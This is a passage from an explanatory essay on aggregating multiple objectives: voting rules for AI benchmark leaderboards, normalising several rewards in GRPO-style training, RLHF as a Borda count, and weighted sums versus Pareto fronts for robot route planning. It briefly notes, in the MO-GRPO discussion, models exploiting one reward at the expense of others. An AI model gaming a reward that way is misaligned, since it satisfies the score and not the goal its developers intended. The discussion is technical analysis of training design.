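*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied eight voting rules to the leaderboards of three benchmarks. GLUE, with 30 systems, and SuperGLUE, with 22, test language understanding. VALUE, with 7, tests understanding of video and language.

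On GLUE, the average put the human baseline 15th. Plurality, which counts only first places, moved it up to second, and so did the Dowdall rule, which gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Humans were the best on several tests, and both rules heavily reward first places. The Borda count gave largely the same results as the average for the top systems. The way the leaderboard combined scores was therefore part of the reason many researchers at the time took GLUE as evidence that machines had overtaken people at these tasks.

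Rofin and colleagues also measured how often adding a new system changes the order of those already ranked. In each of 50 runs, they started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time, and counted the additions that changed the existing order.

| Rule | Changes per run, GLUE | Changes per run, SuperGLUE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland's rule | 2.8 | 0.9 |
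| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall rule | 9.1 | 4.2 |

Copeland's rule and plurality look steadier than the Borda count, but they separate the systems less well. On GLUE, plurality produced 25 ties, while the Borda count produced none.

In another experiment, Rofin and colleagues ranked seven language models by performance, efficiency and fairness. They recorded four measures of efficiency for every task: power, running time, processor time and carbon emissions. With one vote per measure, the Borda count favoured small, efficient models because the four measures duplicated one objective. RoBERTa, which had the second-best average performance, fell sharply. Giving the three groups of measures weights of 40%, 30% and 30% put DistilBERT first. Ranking the models within each group and then combining the three rankings put ALBERT first.

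### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

The additions in that experiment were random. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for the worst case. On each of eleven benchmarks that rank by mean win rate, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would most change the order of that top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the list, which is six places in a group of 13 models.

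Adding models to a benchmark that averages scores can't change the order of the models already on it, so the researchers tested seven such benchmarks in a different way. They replaced some of a test's correct labels with random ones, which pulls all the scores on that test towards chance but keeps the models in the same order. This multiplies the test's scores by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a constant, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the test less weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, weights that differed by no more than two to one could still move a model 45 places in a list of 100.

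Zhang and Hardt compared this sensitivity with the diversity of the tests, meaning how much the tests' rankings disagree. On the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between sensitivity and diversity was 0.96 when they measured sensitivity by the share of pairs that changed order, and 0.77 when they measured it by the largest move in rank. On the benchmarks that use mean win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

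Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If every test ranks the models in the same order, reweighting the tests or adding a model can't change the result, but a single test would have been enough. Disagreement between tests can also come from noise, which makes a ranking unstable without making the benchmark more informative. Zhang and Hardt suggest that very mixed tests and few restrictions on who could submit a model were both problems for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

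### What leaderboards do now

Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026 use both the Borda count and average scores. *MMTEB* (2025), a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and clustering, ranks by the Borda count, with each task as a voter, and also reports averages. Its tasks use different metrics, so the rankings depend critically on how one combines the scores, as *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks, Languages* (2026) points out. The HELM leaderboards that Zhang and Hardt studied used mean win rates, whereas Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports mean scores.

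Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25% of the total. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in these categories and 26.0 overall. Four more points in any category would add one point to the total, however hard they were to gain. One evaluation uses an Elo rating, which is calculated from contests between models and can shift as more are held. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the official total, which keeps later shifts from changing the total, much as a fixed anchor would. The tests themselves still change, although Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that an August update left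 the rankings largely the same.

*HUMAINE*, a leaderboard from the research-recruitment company Prolific, gives 27 models a Borda-type score based on people's judgements instead of tests. The score estimates how many points a model would get if it were compared once with each of the others, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Newer studies confirm that rankings by position are unstable. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used accuracy, speed and length of output as three voters on HELM's results for MMLU, a set of 57 subject exams. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth and GPT-3.5 up to fourth. On speed, Llama 2 ranked below GPT-3.5 but above Claude 3 Opus. Reversals like this occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

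Majority comparisons don't solve the problem because they can produce cycles, which Gordienko and colleagues found in 51 subjects. In one of these cycles, on formal logic, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two votes to one. GPT-4 answers 65% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 40%, but GPT-3.5 takes 0.41 seconds instead of 0.49 and writes an average of 1.00 bytes instead of 1.17. Few users would give up 25 points of accuracy for those gains, so giving each metric an equal vote is a bigger problem here than the cycle. Gordienko and colleagues also tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics for single-peaked rankings, which rule out cycles. In 1,426 of them, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects.

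Mean win rates do better against a different threat. A developer can train a model on a benchmark's own questions, which raises its score without making it more capable. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top:

| Benchmark | Median number of tests, average score | Median number of tests, mean win rate |
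| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | 16 (28%) | 44.5 (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) | 13 (54%) | 22 (92%) |

A model that has seen the answers to a hard test can beat its rivals on it by a huge margin, which raises its average score but adds no more to its win rate than narrow wins over the same rivals would. This probably explains the difference. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tests to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate. Their analysis keeps the list of rivals fixed. A developer who can submit extra models can also manipulate a win rate by adding a slightly worse copy of a model, which can increase the original's lead over a rival, as route G did for A.

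### Training on several rewards

Developers also combine objectives when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a score, called a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. There may be separate rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. In voting terms, the answers are the options and the rewards are the voters.

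A common training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group. The usual way to apply it to several rewards $r_i$ is to add them first and then normalise the total:

$$A(x) = \frac{r(x) - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}, \qquad r(x) = \sum_i r_i(x)$$

Here sd is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage $A(x)$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The alternative is to normalise each reward separately and then add:

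$$A(x) = \sum_i \frac{r_i(x) - \operatorname{mean}(r_i)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_i)}$$

This is variance-normalised voting. Suppose a customer asks the robot how to open a jammed locker, and the language model writes four answers. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 100, while the other two rewards are 0 or 1:

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Brief | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, each normalised first |
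| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 | −1.56 |
| 2 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 | −1.59 | −1.99 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalised, helpfulness almost entirely determines the result, and training favours the first answer, which is harmful. Normalising each reward before adding them makes training discourage that answer and favour the second. A Borda count would rank the four answers in the same order as separate normalisation.

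*MO-GRPO* (2025) identified this bias towards rewards with high variance and corrected it by reweighting each reward according to its variance. The correction consistently stopped models from exploiting one reward at the expense of the others in tests on simple choice problems, translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and instruction following.

Normalising each reward separately also sets how much each one counts against the others, and this depends on the other answers in the group. For a pass-or-fail reward that a share $p$ of the answers earn, the gap between a pass and a fail after normalisation is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a group of 16, the gap is 2 when eight answers pass and about 4.1 when fifteen pass, so if the reward is for harmlessness, the same harmful answer loses more when the rest are harmless. If all the answers pass, the reward has no effect. Normalisation also stretches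 a reward whose scores differ only by noise to the same spread as the others.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a second reason to normalise each reward separately. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer earns neither. Under GRPO, the other answer gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, it gets 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

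Liu and colleagues' further example, with three answers, is mistaken. The first two answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so all the totals are equal. Normalising the rewards separately would also give every answer an advantage of zero, though Liu and colleagues say it would not. The two rewards are exact opposites, so their normalised scores cancel, as opposite rankings do in a Borda count with two objectives.

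### Experiments with separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues compared their method, GDPO, with ordinary GRPO on three kinds of task. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and rescales the totals over the whole batch of prompts.

The first task was to call software tools correctly, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples and averaged five runs. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%. When the researchers tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format.

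In the second task, three models solved competition mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). These are the results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
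| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made the models' answers much shorter but less accurate, though GDPO reduced accuracy less. Across the three models and five sets of problems, GDPO kept answers within the length limit more often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO overstates its advantage in accuracy.

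The coding results were similar. With two rewards, models trained with GDPO passed more test cases on all four problem sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were nearly the same under both methods, but the GDPO models produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

Liu and colleagues then tried to make length less important in the mathematics task. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, but at 0.25 noticeably more answers to AIME problems ran over the limit. They attribute this to a model learning to write briefly much faster than it learns to solve hard problems. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO then raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME to 57.7%, above its level before training, though 12.3% of its answers were too long. An engineer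 who cares mainly about correctness may therefore do better to make the length reward depend on a correct answer than to adjust its weight.

Other groups soon adopted separate normalisation. *C-MORAL* (2026) uses it to design molecules, *APE* (2026) to improve image prompts, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) to train search agents, and *Decomposer* (2026) to turn sheet music into programs.

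### When the voters are people

The reward may come from a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

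Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why this amounts to a Borda count in the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a model free to give every response any score. At the best fit, each response satisfies

$$\text{share of comparisons } y \text{ wins} = \operatorname{average}_z\, \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

where $z$ is a response drawn at random. The left side is the Borda score of $y$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The right side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score must get a higher reward. The voters here are the people who made the comparisons, and helpfulness or brevity matters only to the extent that it affects their choices.

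Reward models can therefore share the Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies. If eight of ten sampled responses are paraphrases of one answer, another response's score depends mostly on how it compares with that answer. Many developers replace people's votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model, and Halpern and colleagues note that the model then follows Copeland's rule instead. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training formulas designed to imitate Copeland's rule and other majority-based rules.

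If the comparisons follow written principles, such as preferring the less harmful response, the objectives are again the voters. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a reward model may then score one response above another even though every principle prefers the second. A true Borda count can't do this. A reward model, however, calculates its scores from features of the text with a limited formula, so not every combination of scores is possible. Fitting the formula to many comparisons between very different responses may therefore put two similar responses in the wrong order. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. They also show that it can't happen with linear formulas under idealised conditions, in which the compared responses differ equally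 often in every direction and always by the same amount.

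## When to use a voting rule, a weighted sum or a search for the Pareto front

The robot's operator can choose weights for the objectives and minimize or maximize the weighted sum, treat each objective as a voter and apply a voting rule, or compute the Pareto front and inspect it. The three approaches differ in what the operator has to do and in which routes they can find.

| | Weighted sum | Voting rule | Pareto front |
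| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people must supply | Exchange rates between objectives | Objectives that deserve roughly equal votes, and for some rules a scale or thresholds | Someone to choose from the front |
| What it can select | Supported options only | Range voting: supported options only. Borda count and approval voting: unsupported ones too | Any option on the front |
| Work for the computer | One search | Enough searches to make a list, then a quick count | Many searches, and more with each objective |

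### What weighted sums miss

Suppose two objectives are scored so that higher is better, and the options are (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their weighted sums are $w$, 0.4 and $1-w$. At least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is always 0.5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the middle option win. If it scored 0.51 on both objectives, it would win with equal weights.

An option is unsupported exactly when some mixture of the others has a better average on every objective. Here, alternating between the two extremes averages 0.5 on both. Route C is only just supported. If it ran close to obstacles for 50 metres instead of 40, no weights would select it. A robot that took B on 48% of its trips, A on 31% and D on 21% would then average 137 seconds, 144.8 kilojoules and 49.9 metres, all below C's 140, 145 and 50.

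Engineers often map a front by running a weighted sum many times with different weights. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, analysed two problems with this practice. It misses unsupported options, and evenly spaced weights give an uneven spread of the supported ones. Suppose the operator cares only about energy and obstacles, so the front is D, C and B. If the operator raises the weight on obstacles from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, D wins the first five runs, C wins only at 50%, and B wins the last five.

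In *Regret-Based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multiobjective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024) saw the same thing when they planned curved paths for a vehicle. Evenly spaced weights produced several nearly identical paths and left a large gap in the front. Their method adds one set of weights at a time, where the paths found so far have the highest regret. Regret is the difference between the best stored path's weighted total and the lowest total possible under the true weights. If the robot had stored only D and B, and a kilojoule and a metre counted equally, its best total would be 190 instead of C's 185, a regret of 5. With a weight of 1 per kilojoule, no weight on metres gives a larger regret, so an operator whose preferences really are a weighted sum loses little by never seeing C.

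### The weighted maximum

One alternative keeps the weights but replaces the sum with a maximum. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization*, choose the path with the lowest value of

$$\max_i w_i f_i(x) + \rho \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\rho$ is a tiny number that only breaks ties. Every option on the front wins under some weights. To select the 50-metre version of C, for example, the operator can set the weights to 1/140, 1/145 and 1/50. Each of C's weighted values is then 1, so another route could have a lower maximum only by beating C on all three objectives. The largest weighted value is 2 for A, 1.31 for B and 1.8 for D.

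Wilde and colleagues ran both formulas with 200 random sets of weights on several problems, including paths around two obstacles and an autonomous car driving near a human driver. The weighted maximum found more distinct compromises and left smaller gaps in the front, though its advantage was smaller in the driving problem.

Minimizing the largest weighted objective makes searching a graph harder than minimizing a weighted sum. When a planner finds two ways to reach a junction, it can discard the one with the higher sum, but it can't safely discard the one with the higher maximum, because the rest of the trip may reverse their order. Suppose one partial path has totals of 6 and 1 on two equally weighted objectives, and another has 4 and 5. The second has the lower maximum so far. But if the rest of the trip adds 1 and 5, the totals become 7 and 6 for the first path and 5 and 10 for the second,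 so the first now has the lower maximum. The problem is NP-hard, whereas a weighted sum needs only an ordinary shortest-path search. On graphs with 2,000 points, a version that kept up to 50 partial paths per point came within 0.1% of the optimum. It took 250 times as long as the ordinary search on average, but still less than three seconds, and using an estimate of the remaining distance cut this to less than half a second.

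The operator still has to find the weights, which Wilde and colleagues list as an open problem. The result depends on the weights even more than with a weighted sum, because any route on the Pareto front can now win.

### Is it a virtue to reach an unsupported option?

The Borda count can reach unsupported options without any weights. In this example, higher scores are again better:

| Option | Scores | Borda points | Total |
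| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1, 0, 0.1 | 3, 0, 1 | 4 |
| Y | 0.1, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0 | 4 |
| Z | 0, 0.1, 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 4 |
| M | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |

M wins the Borda count and beats each of the others on two of the three objectives, but no weighted sum selects it. If the weights add up to 1, M's weighted total is always 0.3. The weighted totals of X, Y and Z add up to 1.1, so at least one of them is 1.1/3 (about 0.367) or more.

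Whether M is a good choice depends on how often the robot has to choose. If it makes the trip every day, it can rotate among X, Y and Z and average 0.367 on every objective, which is better than M. If it makes the trip once and a score near 0 means a collision or an empty battery, M is the only option that avoids both.

But the Borda count selects M based only on its rank, which is second on every objective. M would get the same 6 points whether its scores were 0.11, when rotating would give more than three times as much, or 0.99, when hardly anyone would hesitate to choose it. An operator who wants to avoid terrible scores should use a rule that depends on how bad the scores are.

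### How much equal weights lose

Range voting is a weighted sum with equal weights on normalised scores, so the main question about it is how much an operator loses by not setting the weights properly. The most encouraging evidence comes from psychology. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared ways of predicting an outcome from several measurements in 1979. These are correlations with the actual outcome:

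| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, with judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time and better than the fitted weights in three rows, though two of those rows are for predictions of the same grades. Dawes divided each measurement by its standard deviation before adding them, so his method is range voting normalised by variance.

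Weights fitted to too few cases do badly. Dawes says 15 or 20 cases are needed for each measurement. Besides, moderate errors in the weights often change the totals very little. For example, if two measurements are uncorrelated, the totals from doubling the first one's weight have a correlation of 0.8 with the totals from doubling the second one's weight.

This argument needs measurements that don't pull against each other. Good students tend to have both good grades and good test scores, but a person choosing among routes faces conflicting objectives by definition. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose two objectives have equal variance and a correlation of $r$, and their true weights are $w$ and $1-w$. The share of the variance in the true totals that equal weights account for is

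$$\frac{1+r}{2\left(1-2w(1-w)(1-r)\right)}$$

With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the share is 80% if the objectives are uncorrelated. But on a front, they are negatively correlated. McClelland simulated two-objective fronts of different shapes and found correlations between −0.73 and −1. For a front shaped like a quarter circle, the correlation is about −0.93 and the share falls to 12.4%. On such a front, ignoring the less important objective is better than weighting the two equally if the more important one deserves more than 58% of the weight.

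The harm is limited because a person needs only one good option, not accurate totals for all of them. The best point on the quarter circle is worth 0.79 with the true weights. Equal weights select the midpoint, which is worth 0.71, a loss of 11%. Ignoring the less important objective selects a point worth 0.75, a loss of 5%.

Conversely, totals can correlate well with the true ones and still lead to the wrong choice. In *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, Stillwell and Edwards (1979) made up eight cars with random scores on four attributes. Removing the four dominated cars changed the correlation between the second and third attributes from 0.06 to −0.89. For a buyer whose true weights were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, equal weights gave totals that had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones but selected a car worth 17.3% less than the best. Similarly, removing only E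 from the robot's routes changes the correlation between time and energy scores from 0.31 to −0.14.

In the 1970s, Denver's policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders when choosing a bullet for the city's police. Researchers proposed equal weights and found a bullet that was better on every count than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, which it was politically, but any sensible weights would have ranked the new bullet above the old one, which it dominated. The weights mattered for choosing among the eight bullets on the Pareto front, where equal weights were harder to justify because injury and harm to bystanders were almost the same measurement.

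Most of the loss disappears if someone can rank the objectives by importance. Stillwell and Edwards report an unpublished simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five objectives, whose true weights were in the ratio 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Among the 100 undominated options, totals computed with equal weights had a correlation of 0.51 with the true totals. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which keep the correct order but are far from the true ratios, raised the correlation to 0.96.

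The standard way to turn an order of importance into weights is what Stillwell and Edwards call rank sum. It gives three objectives weights of 3, 2 and 1, or 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the total. If the operator puts obstacles first, B wins under range voting, whichever objective comes second. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people whose stated weights were right on average but contained random errors. Weights based on stated ratios did best when the errors were small or moderate and tied with weights based on rank order when the errors were large. Both did much better than equal weights.

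If the objectives are pass-or-fail, an even simpler rule can work. *Simple Models for Multiattribute Choice with Many Alternatives* studied a rule that takes the objectives in order of importance and drops the options that fail each one. The rule was highly effective over a range of conditions. But when several lesser objectives could outweigh a major one, it was better to count how many objectives each option passed and use the order of importance only to break ties, which amounts to approval voting with a tie-break. Katsikopoulos, Durbach and Stewart (2018), in *When should we use simple decision models?*, list transparency, trust and reflection among the possible benefits of simple rules, to weigh against any loss of performance.

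### When the front is worth computing

Computing the Pareto front lets a planner choose the weights later. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a public transport planner who wants short journeys and low pollution, and must buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Replanning the whole system every morning may be impossible, so the planner can prepare a set of plans in advance and use the day's price to choose one. Since the final formula is a weighted sum, this set needs only supported plans and can be much smaller than the whole front.

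A new train line that spoils a beautiful view is a different problem, because the planner will never have a price for the view. So the planner has to offer people real alternatives, including unsupported ones, and let them choose.

This works well with two or three objectives. With more, the front stops narrowing the choice. Suppose there are $n$ options with random, independent values on $m$ objectives. If they are sorted by the first objective, only the $k-1$ options ahead of the $k$-th can dominate it, and whether they do depends on the other $m-1$ objectives. The expected number of undominated options is therefore

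$$E(n,m) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{E(k,m-1)}{k}, \qquad E(n,1) = 1$$

For 100 options, this gives:

| Objectives | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of undominated options | 5 | 14 | 28 | 44 | 73 | 94 |

Conflict between the objectives raises these numbers, and agreement lowers them.

The front also gets harder to find as the number of objectives grows. Zhang, Tian and Jin (2014) explain in *A Knee Point-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Many-Objective Optimization* that with more than three objectives, most candidates in an evolutionary search are undominated almost from the start. The search then selects for variety instead of quality and can end with a well-spread set of candidates that are all far from the true front.

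Their remedy is to favour knee points, where a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. They consider these the natural choice when nobody has stated a preference. With two objectives, the knee can be found by drawing a line between the two ends of the front and taking the option farthest from it on the better side. For energy and obstacles, that is C. But the option farthest from the line also has the highest total of normalised scores, so this rule is range voting with scores scaled to the range of the front, and it relies on the same equal weights.

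### Showing a few options instead of all of them

A person can't compare 94 options, so someone has to shorten the list. Boehmer and Wittmann tested their three ways of choosing a shortlist against five requirements. Among them, uniformity means that the listed options are far apart, coverage means that every omitted option is close to a listed one, and directed coverage counts only what the person loses by not seeing an omitted option.

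| Requirement | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improving a listed option never removes it | No | No | Yes |
| Splitting an option into two near-copies doesn't disturb the list | Yes | No | No |
| Making the most extreme option on an objective more extreme never removes it | Yes | No | No |
| A standout option is always listed | No | No | Yes |
| An outlier is always listed | No | Yes | No |

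An outlier is farther from every other option than any two of the others are from each other. A standout has a larger total advantage over each rival, summed over the objectives where it is better, than any rival has over it. None of the robot's four undominated routes is a standout.

No method meets more than two of the requirements, and the last three suit different purposes. An operator who wants to know how much the routes can differ needs to see the extreme ones, while an operator who is about to choose a route should at least see the standout.

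The choice of method had large effects in Boehmer and Wittmann's experiments. With shortlists chosen for directed coverage, the option farthest from the list was on average 1.6 to 4.8 times as far away as with the best possible shortlist, but these lists contained slightly better options overall on the two-objective fronts. Adding options to a very short list helped a lot, but the gains soon became small.

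Choosing the best shortlist is also NP-hard when the objectives are rankings or pass-or-fail, if there is no limit on the number of objectives. Whether it is NP-hard for exactly three rankings is an open question. Boehmer and Wittmann nevertheless found the best shortlists with standard optimisation software, on fronts of up to 200 options.

### Other rules without hand-set weights

Several other rules avoid hand-set weights. Four of them give these results on the normalised scores of the robot's routes:

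| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Winner | Winner with F added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best worst score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | C | B |
| Nash product | 0 | 0.062 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 0 | C | B |
| Distance to the ideal point (lowest wins) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.42 | C | B |
| Share of all possible weights | 54% | 38% | 2% | 6% | 0% | A | B |

The first rule chooses the option whose worst score is highest. It suits an operator who fears one terrible result more than several mediocre ones, and it assumes that a score of 0.55 is equally bad on every objective. It also lets a low score on one objective eliminate an option, even if nobody cares much about that objective. Suppose the operator adds the number of turns as a minor fourth objective, and C, the best compromise, has 12 turns while every other route has 11. C then scores 0 on turns and loses, leaving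 B and D tied at 0.10.

The Nash product, named after John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, multiplies an option's scores. It favours balanced scores but takes all of them into account, not only the worst. Changing an objective's unit or the value that scores 1 doesn't affect the ranking. The value that scores 0 matters a great deal, because an option with a single 0 gets a product of 0. If the operator gives a score of 0 to 300 seconds, 300 kilojoules and 120 metres, B narrowly beats C.

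The ideal point combines the best value on each objective, here 100 seconds, 100 kilojoules and 0 metres. No route achieves all three, so the rule picks the nearest one. The winner depends on how distance is measured. Adding up the gaps on the three objectives is equivalent to range voting, and A wins. Straight-line distance squares the gaps first, which penalises large ones more, and C wins. Judging each route by its largest gap is the same as choosing the route with the best worst score.

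The last rule considers every possible set of weights and calculates how often each option would come first. C wins under only 2% of them, and an unsupported option never wins. The rule treats all weights on the normalised scores as equally plausible, which is a strong assumption. It is more useful for checking how much the weights matter. If the operator is sure that going from the worst to the best obstacle distance is worth at least as much as going from worst to best on time or on energy, B wins under 95% of the remaining weights, so there is little reason to find out the exact ones.

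All four rules switch to B when F joins the list, because they use the same relative scale as range voting. Adding a bad route can therefore change their choice, even though they avoid hand-set weights. Fixed anchors would prevent this entirely for the first three rules.

### Choosing a method

A weighted sum is best when somebody can state the exchange rates between objectives in real units and defend them. If one objective clearly matters more, rough weights that rank the objectives correctly are still better than equal weights. The operator should check that the sum can reach the kind of compromise they want, and use a weighted maximum if it can't.

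A search for the Pareto front is best when there are two or three objectives, a person has time to choose, and the decision is worth that time. For example, a hospital buying a scanner can study the front, but a robot that must choose a route every few minutes can't ask a person each time.

Voting suits the remaining cases, where there are many objectives and nobody is available to judge the trade-offs, or where people agree on the objectives but not on the weights. The objectives should matter about equally, and none should be a near-copy of another. Range voting with fixed anchors suits cases where the measurements are reliable. The Borda count suits cases where the data are rankings, provided there are at least three objectives and nobody can fill the list of options with near-copies. Approval voting suits requirements that are set independently of the options, such as deadlines. If the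 operator needs a complete ranking instead of one winner, Munda recommends rules based on majority comparisons over the Borda count.

The operator should apply hard limits before using any of these methods. Munda's example is a sustainability index in which clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water. Sums and Borda counts both allow this kind of exchange, so an operator who would never accept it has to rule it out first. A limit of 80 metres near obstacles excludes routes A and D. The operator can remove dominated routes before or after applying the limit, because any route that dominates a permitted one is itself permitted. Either way, only B and C remain. On a relative scale, B's 2-second lead over C now counts as a full point, so fixed anchors are even more important for a short list than for a long one. With the anchors used earlier, B beats C by 2.13 to 1.98.

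Computing the Pareto front first and then voting on the options in it combines two of the approaches. Dominated options then cannot tie for first place under approval voting, and the vote includes compromises that a search for each objective's best option would miss. Missing such compromises hurt VBMO on some of its game maps. The Borda count is unsuitable for this vote when there are only two objectives, because every option on the front would tie.

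An operator can also run several rules and step in only when they disagree. Range voting chooses A from the original five routes, the Borda count chooses B, and approval voting with the average as its threshold chooses C. These three make a reasonable shortlist for the robot to show its operator. If nobody answers, the robot can use a default agreed in advance.

Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same list of routes and give the objectives equal votes. Adding route F makes range voting and the Borda count agree on B, although F has no bearing on whether B is better than A. A program can test whether the winner depends on the list or the equal votes by removing each losing route in turn and counting each objective twice in turn, and can ask the operator whenever the winner changes.
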